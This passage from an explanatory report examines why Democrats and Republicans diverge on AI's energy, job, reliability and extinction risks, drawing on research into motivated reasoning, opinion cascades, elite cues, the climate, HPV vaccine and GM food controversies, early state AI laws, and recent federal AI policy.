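Kahan and colleagues argue that people can have good reason to adopt their group's factual beliefs. Suppose a good policy on data centres would be worth $1,000 a year to a voter, and the voter's opinion has one chance in ten million of deciding the policy. Being right is then worth a hundredth of a cent a year, while disagreeing with friends and colleagues could do the voter far more harm. The 2012 paper gives the examples of an oil-refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change and an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Colleagues might shun either of them, and neither could affect the climate by changing their mind.

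If everyone reasons like this, a country can fail to act on a danger that threatens all its citizens. Kahan and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by grazing one more animal but together they ruin the pasture.

One weakness of the argument is that colleagues can only punish what they hear. The refinery worker could protect the job by keeping quiet at lunch while still worrying in private. Kahan and colleagues reply that the process is mostly unconscious, and that people also want to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with their own side. That may be right, but it is a psychological claim that the calculation about votes and friendships doesn't establish.

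The argument also applies only to beliefs that signal group membership, and Kahan and colleagues think few do. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones cause cancer. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found little partisan disagreement on most of the scientific controversies they studied, even though people expect those controversies to be partisan.

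### Failed replications

Motivated numeracy became one of the best-known findings in the study of political disagreement, but other teams have struggled to repeat it. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted one independent team that had reproduced it, in Australia, six that had failed to, and three that had found mixed results. It put *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) in the mixed group, though other researchers describe that study as a failed replication. The failures include *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), which gave 1,114 people tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them.

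The original team objected that some of these studies used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. In *Key Insight* (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017), a guest writer on Kahan's site also questioned whether one reported failure was a convincing replication.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet the objection about samples. They used a nationally representative American panel, confirmed with one of the original researchers that it was good enough, and recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the first study. Each person read a table with the original numbers about one of five policies: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

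People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their side, but skill with numbers helped equally whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the original topic, having the data on their side tended to help less numerate people more, raising their chance of a correct answer by 19 points, compared with 2 points for more numerate people.

This is the stronger of the two studies. Political loyalty seems to affect how people read evidence, by about 9 points on a hard problem, but the evidence that it affects clever people more is now poor. In disputes about AI, there is no good reason to expect that being able to follow the technical arguments makes people more partisan.

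### Honest reasoners who disagree

Even the 9 points may not all come from a wish to side with one's group. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that the two most common kinds of experiment affect more than people's motives. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, which also changes how well it fits with what the person already believes. In the other, they attribute the same information to different parties, which also changes how much the person trusts the source.

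An earlier experiment by Kahan shows how hard it is to tell vanity from reasonable doubt. Participants judged a test of open-minded thinking. Some were told that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that climate sceptics do. Each side rated the test as more valid when told that its own people scored higher. Vanity could explain this, but someone who thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming also has good reason to doubt a test of open-mindedness on which sceptics excel, just as anyone would doubt a thermometer that read 40 degrees in a snowstorm.

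Kahan's gun experiment also produced a result that supports the objection. People in the political middle were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and they suggested that many people across the political spectrum already expected a gun ban not to work. If so, an expectation with no partisan motive affected people's answers about as much as party did among the less numerate.

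Two honest people can come to disagree after reading the same report. For example, Ann and Ben both think there is a 40% chance that a planned AI data centre will raise household electricity bills in their county. The local power company then publishes a report concluding that it won't.

Ann thinks the company is fairly honest. She estimates that it would publish a reassuring report 90% of the time if bills were going to stay the same and 30% of the time if they were going to rise. Ben remembers a similar report that came out just before a large increase, and he thinks the company commissions such reports mainly when it has bad news to hide. He estimates the chance of a reassuring report at 80% if bills will rise and 40% if they won't.

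Bayes' rule gives the chance that each of them should now assign to a rise. It divides the probability of a rise and a reassuring report together by the total probability of a reassuring report:

Ann: (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

Ben: (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.57

Ann and Ben started in agreement and ended 39 points apart, though neither wanted a particular answer or made a mistake in reasoning. If people who share Ann's experience of the company tend to be Republicans and people who share Ben's tend to be Democrats, a pollster will find a partisan gap. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection to research on climate opinion. They argued that a person who only wants to be accurate will still discount a source they consider unreliable,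 so the results look the same as motivated reasoning.

A gap between two people's beliefs can survive even when they trust a source equally. Suppose Cara thinks there is a 60% chance that a claim is true and Dan thinks 20%, and both hear that it is true from a source they know to be right two times in three. Cara should move to 75% and Dan to 33%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 42.

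Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, judged people against this kind of calculation. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, eight flattering to each party, and asked how likely each was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times in three. They later judged the statements again. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the answer Bayes' rule gives.

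Higher scorers did respond more differently than lower scorers to welcome and unwelcome news, but this is weak evidence of bias because the difference came mainly from low scorers, who moved too far on news that hurt their side and not far enough on news that helped it. The experiment is also limited because its participants came from a website for paid online work, and because a bare "true" from an unnamed source is very different from a senator's speech or a hostile headline.

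The same paper describes a 1987 study in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed women research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease. The heavy coffee drinkers criticised the research more than the other women did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. An AI enthusiast who scoffs at a report on chatbot errors may likewise start to check the chatbot's answers, a change that researchers would miss if they recorded only the scoffing.

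Prior beliefs don't fully explain why people's answers follow their politics. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people what they thought about each topic before showing them the table. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior belief and 8 points more likely when it matched their politics, holding the other constant in each case. They only had to say what the table showed, so their opinions about the policy should have been irrelevant. But prior beliefs can still affect who finds a mistake in a difficult calculation, because people have a reason to check their work when an answer seems absurd. One question about a topic also won't capture everything a person has heard about it.

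It also doesn't settle where Ann's and Ben's trust came from. If Ben distrusts the company because his friends do, his group has still indirectly influenced his belief. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) lists the role of prior beliefs among the field's still-open questions.

### Paying for correct answers

Some partisan gaps in survey answers don't reflect real differences in belief. For example, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, when it fell. Republicans who give this answer may believe it, or they may be expressing their dislike of Clinton, which is called expressive responding.

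In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues tested whether people give fewer partisan answers when they have a reason to be accurate. They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions with partisan overtones and offered some of them small payments for correct answers. Payment shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% in a national survey and about 60% in a second, online experiment. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%, which suggests that many people who give a partisan answer know they are guessing.

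Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna published similar results the same year in *You Cannot be Serious*. They surveyed two nationally representative samples about the state of the economy, which supporters of the president's party usually describe more favourably than its opponents do. Some participants could earn money for accurate answers, and others only read an on-screen request to be accurate. Both the money and the request reduced the partisan gap. The effect of the request suggests that some people normally treat a factual question as an invitation to give their opinion.

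These experiments may exaggerate how much people agree. Participants who want the money will give the answer the researchers are likely to count as correct, whether or not they believe it. Similarly, in Kahan's work on evolution, religious people gave the scientific answer when the question asked what the theory holds. The experiments' questions also had answers anyone could look up, and people may be more sincere about things nobody can check.

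If paying for correct answers had the same effect on beliefs about AI, the 21-point gap in Annenberg's summer survey on whether AI will harm the environment would shrink to about 9 points, close to the smallest gap a survey of that size can reliably detect. The 9-point figure is only an illustration, because Annenberg asked about the next ten years and nobody can pay for correct answers until the outcome is known.

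### Disliking the remedy

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay proposed a different motive in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They suggested that people sometimes deny a problem because accepting it seems to commit them to a remedy they dislike. Conservatives may doubt climate change because they dislike the taxes and regulations they most often hear proposed, rather than because climate scientists are liberals.

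In one of their experiments, people read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a proposed policy. When the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans thought temperatures would rise by at least that much. When it relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

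Liberals reacted the same way to a remedy they disliked. In an experiment on violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control who read a proposal to loosen gun laws were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The samples were small, between 120 and 188 people in each experiment. If about 40 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the 33-point difference has a margin of error of around 20 points, so the true effect could be modest. People may also have taken the policy as a clue to the statement's reliability. A scientific claim presented with a carbon tax looks like a campaigner's claim to someone who distrusts environmental campaigners. If so, this is another case like that of Ben and the power company.

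### Predictions for the AI claims

Politicians and parties usually decide which position a group defends, but the four explanations predict different patterns once the group has a position. The table applies each explanation to the four claims about AI.

| Explanation | Too much energy and water | Job losses | Unreliability | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-protective cognition | Wide gap, because one person's mistake costs them nothing | Wide gap about the country, narrow about a person's own job | Narrow gap among people who rely on AI | Wide gap, for the same reason as energy |
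| Different priors and trust | Gap shrinks where both sides trust the measurements | Gap lasts until forecasts come due | Narrow gap, because users in both parties see the same errors | Gap lasts, because there is little shared evidence |
| Expressive responding | Payment shrinks the gap | Payment shrinks it for short-term forecasts | Payment shrinks the gap | Payment is no use without a known answer |
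| Solution aversion | Republicans doubt the harm more if the remedy is a limit on data centres than if it is more power stations | Republicans doubt it more if the remedy is a tax on automation than if it is retraining | Republicans doubt it more if the remedy is regulation than if it is competition | Republicans doubt it more if the remedy is a global treaty than if it is American research |

Identity-protective cognition should be weakest where a mistaken belief harms the person who holds it. A worker who wrongly thinks their job is safe may not retrain, and a student who trusts a chatbot too much may fail an exam, but being wrong about how much electricity data centres use doesn't harm the person who is wrong.

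In Quinnipiac's March survey, the parties barely differed on people's fears for their own jobs or on trust in what AI tells them, but they differed clearly on job opportunities in general. In YouGov's figures, liberals and conservatives also differed clearly on AI ending humanity.

The narrow gap is roughly what the theory predicts, but it doesn't confirm the theory. Democrats and Republicans both know their own jobs and have used chatbots, so they have similar information, and honest reasoning from it would also produce a narrow gap. The evidence is also inconsistent. Annenberg found a wide gap in workers' fears for their own jobs, and Narrative Strategies found almost no gap on loss of control.

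The experiment on energy messages by Brodeur and colleagues comes closest to testing how people respond to evidence about AI. Participants shifted their views a long way in whichever direction the message pointed, further than people defending a fixed position would have. But the experiment took place before the parties diverged on the issue, so there was little partisan difference to explain at that time.

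No one seems to have tested for expressive responding about AI, though it would be the easiest of the four to test. A pollster could ask what share of American electricity data centres used in 2023 (4.4%), pay half the respondents for answers close to the truth, and compare the gap between the parties in the two halves. The same method would work for a model's score on a published test. For jobs, the pollster could ask for next year's official employment figure in an occupation such as translation and pay when the figure comes out. The method wouldn't work for extinction, which has no comparable figure to check answers against.

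Solution aversion also seems to be untested for AI. Brodeur and colleagues found that reading about AI's energy use made people slightly more supportive of strict environmental rules, but solution aversion is the reverse effect, in which people's views of the rules shape their beliefs about the harm. It offers another reading of the survey by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in which people who expected AI to replace workers also favoured taxes on automation. Some of them may have favoured such taxes first, and so come to believe that AI would replace workers.

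The effect may be weaker for AI than for climate change, because a majority of Republicans already want the government to do more to regulate AI. It may be stronger for claims about extinction, because the remedies that alignment researchers discuss include international agreements, and six in ten Republican voters would prefer that the United States act alone.

Researchers could test motivated numeracy on AI harms by changing only the labels on the original table. The rows could be towns with and without a new data centre, and the columns could count the towns where household bills rose faster or slower than the state average. Reversing the headings for half the participants would show whether Democrats and Republicans misread the same numbers in opposite directions. Asking participants beforehand what they expected, as Stagnaro and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of party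 loyalty from that of prior belief.

### A trial on AI and identity

One experiment on AI and identity is under way, though it won't answer most of these questions. In August 2026 Siyu Wang of Villanova University registered a trial with 600 to 800 participants, described in Wang (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*. Participants first say what they expect AI to do. A third of them then reflect on their economic group, a third reflect on their cultural group, and the rest do neither. Finally, everyone answers policy questions about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI.

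The trial was due to finish on 1 November 2026, and the registry listed no results in late October. The results will show whether thinking about a group changes what people want done about AI, but not whether it changes what they believe AI will do, because participants state their expectations before the reflection task. The groups are economic and cultural, so the trial won't directly test the effect of party.

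The trial may also miss smaller effects. Wang calculates that it would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how economic and cultural reflection affect two groups of people only if that difference were at least about half a standard deviation. That is a large effect for a short reflection exercise, so even if the trial finds no effect, identity could still have a moderate influence on opinion about AI.

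## How does a new issue acquire a party side?

Neither American party's principles determine whether its members should worry about AI. A conservative could fear that AI will upset settled jobs and communities, or welcome it as a product of private companies. A liberal could fear the power of those companies, or welcome better medicine. Republicans were the more worried party in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats clearly were. Other issues have acquired party sides in similar ways, partly through chance, the positions politicians took, and the remedies and allies that campaigners chose while the issue was new.

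### Twenty unfamiliar issues in ten worlds

In an opinion cascade, people take their cue from those who answered before them, so a few early answers influence many later ones. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested whether cascades can lead a party to adopt a position it might just as easily have opposed.

Researchers chose 20 statements on subjects with no obvious party side, such as banning cryptocurrencies and whether life will be better in 100 years. They recruited 2,271 Democrats and Republicans in equal numbers and assigned them at random to ten groups, called "worlds". In eight of the worlds, a statement appeared in blue if Democrats there had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the parties were level. Each answer updated the colour for the next person. People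 in the other two worlds always saw purple, so they learned nothing about earlier answers.

In the two worlds without colours, the parties did not differ reliably on any statement, and the average gap between them was 8 to 11 points. In the worlds with colours, the average gap was 21 points among people with weaker party loyalty and 29 among those with strong loyalty.

Which party supported a statement could differ from one world to another. In two worlds, Democrats supported a statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, while in two others their positions were reversed. Macy and colleagues found reversals like this on 13 of the 20 statements. Between any two of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement differed 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

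The answers of the first ten people in a world predicted the later gap well, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap in the worlds without colours, which shows what each party's members thought on their own, predicted it less well. Macy and colleagues give that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

A weak influence was enough to produce these gaps. People who saw colours sided with their own party's earlier answers 62% of the time, compared with 51% for people who didn't. Suppose a statement has turned blue, after which each Democrat agrees with probability 0.62 and each Republican with probability 0.38. The parties will end up about 24 points apart. Luck matters mostly at the start. Among the next ten people, five from each party, there is a 13% chance that more Republicans than Democrats will agree, but among the next hundred the chance is about 0.5%.

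The colours also caused opinions on different statements to cluster. Opinions on 129 of the 190 possible pairs of statements were significantly correlated in at least one world, but the correlations in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those in another. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to be gloomier about life in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), and in another they tended to be more hopeful (0.20).

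In a second experiment, 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. Before predicting, they had to choose a reason why their party might lean as it did. This time the first ten answers predicted the later gap less well (0.42) than the parties' own leanings did (0.69). Chance seems to have the most influence when people follow others without thinking much about the content.

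### Cascades and the reversal on AI

The experiment makes the reversal in worry about AI less surprising, because it shows that a party's members can settle on either side of a new issue. But in the experiment, once a statement had turned clearly red or blue, it tended to stay that way, and Macy and colleagues found no sign of the worlds converging as more people answered. If early Republican worry had started a simple cascade, Republicans should have remained the worried party, but their lead in Pew's polls had disappeared by 2025.

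The 2023 gap may not yet have reflected party positions. At 13 points, it was only slightly wider than the gaps between Democrats and Republicans who knew nothing about each other's answers. The 22-point and 24-point gaps in the September 2026 polls are closer to those in the worlds with colours. The comparison is rough, since everyone had heard of AI by then and the polls asked different questions. Alternatively, Republicans may have had a position in 2023 that an influence stronger than other people's answers later overturned.

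The experiment included no politicians, news coverage or conversation between participants. Macy and colleagues expect that conversation would have made social influence much stronger. They chose statements on which few people had firm views, so the results apply better to vague unease about AI than to checkable claims, such as how much electricity a data centre uses.

### Whether voters follow politicians

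Outside an experiment, the early movers with the largest audiences are often politicians, whose statements act as elite cues. Macy and colleagues cite an example from the political scientist John Zaller. Republicans generally disliked government control of the economy, but ordinary Republicans abruptly changed their view when Richard Nixon, a Republican president, imposed wage and price controls in 1971.

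Researchers can't easily tell from a single poll whether voters follow politicians or choose politicians who already agree with them. Suppose a senator comes out against data centres, and a later poll finds that most of the senator's supporters oppose them too. Opponents of data centres may have switched to the senator, or existing supporters may have adopted the senator's position. Researchers can distinguish the two with a panel survey, in which they interview the same people more than once, because it records what each person thought before the announcement.

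In *Follow the leader?*, Lenz (2012) used panel data from several countries and periods and concluded that people mostly adopt the positions of politicians they already prefer, and that they judge politicians more by performance than by policy. *Following Their Leaders* (2023) goes further, arguing that the elite designs policies and the electorate has little say.

In studies summarised in EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S*, politicians sent voters letters stating their position on an issue. Voters who had opposed that position became more likely to support it, and they showed little sign of punishing politicians for disagreeing with them. Adding a long justification did not clearly help. EGAP, a network of researchers who run political experiments, cautions that the pattern may not hold for every issue.

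*Which Parties Can Lead Opinion?* points out that people may follow a party out of loyalty, or because they infer that a party they trust has picked the option that suits their interests or values. That inference relies on the same kind of sensible trust that can lead two honest people to opposite conclusions about a power company's report.

Cues from a party's leaders can also push the other party's voters away. Merkley and Stecula (2018), cited in Leifeld and Fisher's *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (2025), found that Republican voters responded to Democratic leaders' cues on climate change by moving in the opposite direction. A politician who champions a cause may therefore win over one party's voters and lose the other's.

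Voters don't always follow their party's leaders, however. On AI, for example, Republicans turned against building data centres nearby in 2026 while a Republican president was promoting them. Residents can see a building site and read an electricity bill for themselves, so leaders probably have more influence over beliefs about distant or future harms. *Follow the (ISSUE) Leader?* (2019) notes that scholars still disagree about the direction of influence between leaders and voters, and that some have criticised Lenz's work.

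### Climate change

American environmentalism shows that a party can change its position on an issue without changing its principles. In the 1970s Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (Heninger, 2024) describes how this gap closed by the end of the 1980s, even though the Republican Party under Ronald Reagan wanted less regulation. In 1988 the Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. In 1992 it approved the UN framework treaty on climate change without a recorded vote.

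In the 1990s, Republican support for environmental spending fell sharply while Democratic support stayed about the same. Gallup found that the gap between the parties on whether global warming would seriously threaten people's own way of life grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

Several events could have contributed to the partisan split over climate change. Fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose climate policy, and conservative think tanks began publishing doubts about the science. Al Gore, a Democrat who had led congressional hearings on climate change, became vice-president in 1993. That year the administration proposed an energy tax, which failed, and Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994. In 1997 Gore flew to Japan to rescue the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions from rich countries only, though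 the Senate had already voted unanimously against such terms. Overall opinion changed little between surveys taken before and after the treaty debate, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans moved away from it.

Heninger concludes that individual choices made environmentalism partisan, rather than anything inherent in it. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of Heninger's longer report, environmentalists and climate scientists sought Democratic allies and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Flawed legislation then gave fossil-fuel companies an opportunity.

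*A review of why did environmentalism become partisan* disputes this. The reviewer found little evidence that environmentalists could have won over congressional Republicans, and objected that the report under review reached its conclusion by ruling out alternatives. The reviewer suggests instead that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and that the conflict came to a head when serious policies arrived in the 1990s. Lindvall, in *Den konfliktfyllda amerikanska klimatpolitiken*, dates the division to the energy crisis of the 1970s and describes the Republican Party as closely tied to fossil-fuel interests ever since.

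The international evidence fits both accounts. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 rich countries, the gap between left and right on willingness to change one's life for the climate was almost twice as wide in the United States as in any other country surveyed. There was no significant gap in Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. Heninger takes this as evidence that the American division was avoidable. But all of these except Britain produce little oil, gas or coal, so they lack a large domestic industry with a reason to fight climate policy. Britain, which has North Sea oil and gas, is the best single case for Heninger. Lindvall's dates are harder to reconcile with the closing of the gap among voters in the 1980s, though politicians may have divided before voters did.

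Leifeld and Fisher ask whether the division, once established, is lasting or whether politicians increase and decrease it. On what they call the intrinsic account, climate beliefs have become part of people's identity and the two sides keep moving apart. On the instrumental account, politicians play up differences when an event gives them an opponent to blame, so visible polarization rises and falls.

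To test this, they coded 1,150 testimonies to Congress and 5,256 newspaper articles from four swing states, mostly from 2013 to 2017. For each period they measured how far speakers formed two opposed blocs. In Congress, polarization peaked between May and September 2015, around the release of the Clean Power Plan, Barack Obama's rules on power-station emissions. It then fell and was low in the summer of 2016, during a presidential campaign. Polarization was also low at the time of a deadly typhoon, a severe cold spell and major scientific reports.

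Leifeld and Fisher conclude that the instrumental account fits better. However, their measure rises with the number of speakers, so a busier debate scores as more polarized partly because of how the measure is built. They also chose which events to count as political, and included the Paris climate conference because of Obama's role. Their evidence covers public statements, so voters' underlying beliefs could have kept drifting apart while politicians talked about something else.

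The division over climate change has since reached government science. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes a 2025 report, published by the Department of Energy, in which five scientists with reputations as contrarians expected policy to have "undetectably small direct impacts on the global climate". People who want to defer to the government's experts on climate change can now choose between experts who disagree.

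### The HPV vaccine and genetically modified food

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer, became controversial much faster. American regulators approved the first version, made by the drug company Merck, in June 2006 for girls and women only. Merck then lobbied states to require it for schoolgirls. In February 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, issued an order requiring it, and the legislature overturned the order within months. By then the argument had turned to teenage sex, parents' authority and Merck's profits.

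Kahan compares the HPV vaccine with the hepatitis B vaccine, which also protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer. Most states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements in the 1990s with little public argument. Health agencies made most of the decisions, and parents heard about the vaccine from their children's doctors. In Kahan's view, Merck's campaign for a quick mandate moved the HPV decision into legislatures and television news, where people learned about the vaccine and its political meaning at the same time. Perry's role also shows that one Republican's cue can fail when other conservatives send the opposite one.

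The dispute over the HPV vaccine did not become entrenched the way the climate dispute did. By 2022, about three quarters of American teenagers had received at least one dose. Parents had mostly gone back to hearing about the vaccine in a doctor's office, which supports Kahan's explanation. The Covid pandemic later made vaccines in general partisan, however.

Genetically modified (GM) food had many features of a partisan dispute. Large companies sold it, environmental groups campaigned against it, and the public disagreed with scientists. In Pew surveys published in 2015, 88% of the members of a large American scientific society thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Yet in 2016 Pew found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for health than other food.

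| | Climate change | HPV vaccine | GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent early advocates | Al Gore and other Democrats | Merck, then a Republican governor | Seed companies and politicians from farming states |
| Remedy in dispute | Energy taxes and treaty limits | A school requirement for girls | Labels on packets |
| Existing dispute it joined | Regulation and the size of government | Teenage sex and parents' rights | None that clearly divided the parties |
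| Result | Wide and lasting party gap | Sharp early conflict, then wide uptake | Almost no party gap |

The parties' leaders never took opposite sides on GM food. Farmers grew it in states that elected politicians of both parties, and Congress passed a national labelling law in 2016 with votes from both. Opponents included people on the left who distrusted large companies and people on the right who preferred natural food. Labelling also requires less of the public than a tax or a mandate. Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, and if Macy and colleagues are right, the outcome was partly luck.

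### Four triggers in state legislatures

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied early American laws on AI and identified four features of a debate that can set off a partisan split:

- how people define the problem;
- which policy tool they propose;
- which stakeholders take part;
- which policy field they place the issue in, such as criminal justice or education.

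A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 received 129 replies, a response rate of about 2%. About 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The parties agreed on general questions. About 65% of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant party difference, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans regarded its social and ethical risks as a major concern.

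Democratic and Republican legislators in the survey disagreed about how to regulate AI and about the risks of particular uses. Support for formal government regulation was 67% among Democrats and 38% among Republicans. The share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits was 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans for police use, 65% and 29% for autonomous weapons, and 30% and 18% for automating jobs. The gap on jobs could easily be chance, since the sample included only about 43 Democrats. Legislators who answer an unsolicited survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the sample may not represent legislators in general.

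Jacobson and colleagues also examined how four cases of AI regulation passed between 2019 and 2022. The Illinois case has two stages.

| Law | Problem that dominated the debate | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that helps courts decide on bail | Secrecy, after opponents disputed claims of racial bias | Public access to how the software works | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notify applicants and get their consent | Bipartisan |
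| Illinois 2021, AI in hiring | Racial bias | Report applicants' race to the state | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers test their systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including bias | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

In Idaho, the sponsor first presented the bill as a protection against racial bias, and some Republicans objected that no such bias existed. The sponsor then emphasised that nobody could see how the software scored defendants, dropped the requirement to prove it free of bias, and won over every legislator. One of the bill's main supporters was the trade group for bail insurers, who stood to lose business if courts used software to release more defendants without bail. An industry that AI threatens can therefore bring Republicans to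 support regulation.

Witnesses may also have made a difference in Colorado. Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill, twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022 six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed them. Legislators treated the 2022 bill as an issue for schools as well as policing. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping, which means placing an issue in the policy field where the politics are most favorable.

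In the Colorado comparison, more Republicans voted for a pause on purchases than for a duty to test and report, even though the pause is stricter. This doesn't support a simple rule about policy tools. The bills also differed in the problem they addressed, their witnesses and their field, so the comparison can't show which difference changed the votes.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law. A bill that splits the parties usually passes only where one party is in control, as Democrats were in Colorado, so leaving out bills that failed because of partisan conflict probably makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was. The cases also predate ChatGPT. Jacobson and colleagues warn that some of the agreement was shallow, with Republicans accepting mild rules to avoid stricter ones and Democrats accepting them as a first step.

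The idea of policy fields helps explain why the party gap varies from one AI harm to another. Complaints about data centres' emissions are part of an environmental dispute that has divided the parties for 30 years, and the party gap on AI is widest there. Chatbot errors aren't traditionally either party's issue, and Democrats and Republicans trust AI's answers about equally little. Job losses are in between. However, this explanation was made after the fact, and it doesn't account for why Republicans were the more worried party in 2023.

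*The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) argues that partisans have polarized by whole areas of policy, not one issue at a time. If that is right, claims about different AI harms could end up on the same party side. Voters who come to see AI as a question of regulating business may apply their party's usual view of regulation to claims about energy, jobs and extinction.

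### How far the climate comparison goes

Opinion on AI resembles early opinion on climate change in some ways. Both issues began with broad concern in both parties, and both drew in companies with a lot to lose from regulation. *Polarizing Climate Politics in America* (Fisher, Galli Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found that influential people in climate policy were most deeply divided over the type of policy instrument and the federal government's role in regulating emissions. State legislators were divided over similar questions about AI. People who dislike a proposed remedy could then come to doubt the harm itself, an effect called solution aversion.

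But climate change is an extreme case. In a 2023 Pew survey about 21 possible priorities for the president and Congress, the party gaps on the environment and climate change were 47 and 46 points, about ten points wider than on any other subject. Many scientific disputes, including the one over GM food, never become so divided by party, so looking only at climate change would overstate how often early alliances with one party lead to deep division. Heninger's research explains an unusual outcome, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to share it.

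Fossil-fuel companies had a common interest in playing down the harm from their product, but the AI industry has not taken a single position on extinction risk, since the heads of several leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on it. The workers and companies that AI threatens are spread across the economy, and those workers vote for both parties. Many people also have some evidence of their own about how reliable chatbots are because they use them, while few people measure the temperature of the atmosphere themselves.

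The most worrying part of the climate history is that the party gap kept growing after its original causes had weakened. The Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2001, and a few years later major newspapers largely stopped presenting the basic science as an even contest. Partisanship did not help the environmental movement. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* reports flat or falling public support and fewer major laws as the division grew. Opinion on AI has not settled in this way. The parties swapped places within three years, and nothing similar appears in the climate polls since the 1990s.

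## How did AI enter American party politics?

In 2023 neither American party had a settled position on AI. By the end of 2026 Democrats had won both chambers of Congress after a campaign full of attacks on data centres, and a Republican president was one of the few national politicians still praising the centres. Politicians took up the four claims about AI's harms at different times, and politicians in both parties backed some of them.

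### Biden's order and its repeal

The claim that AI could cause human extinction was the first of the four to be taken seriously in Washington. In May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. By September the two senators were proposing to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI.

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to give the government the results of safety tests on their most powerful models. The dangers it named included models that could evade human control. It also directed federal agencies to protect workers and prevent biased decisions, so a Democratic president had endorsed several quite different worries about AI in one document.

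Republicans could oppose all the AI policies in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order by opposing the order itself. They promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". Donald Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and three days later signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy.

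Energy use did not yet divide the parties. A few Democrats had proposed a bill in 2024 to measure AI's environmental effects, but six days before leaving office Biden signed an order offering federal land for very large data centres if the builders arranged clean power.

### The case for speed

The Trump administration argues that the country that leads in AI will lead economically and militarily, that China is close behind, and that delay is therefore dangerous. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published an AI Action Plan that promised faster permits for data centres and rejected "radical climate dogma". The White House now opposed claims about both extinction and energy, treating these worries as obstacles.

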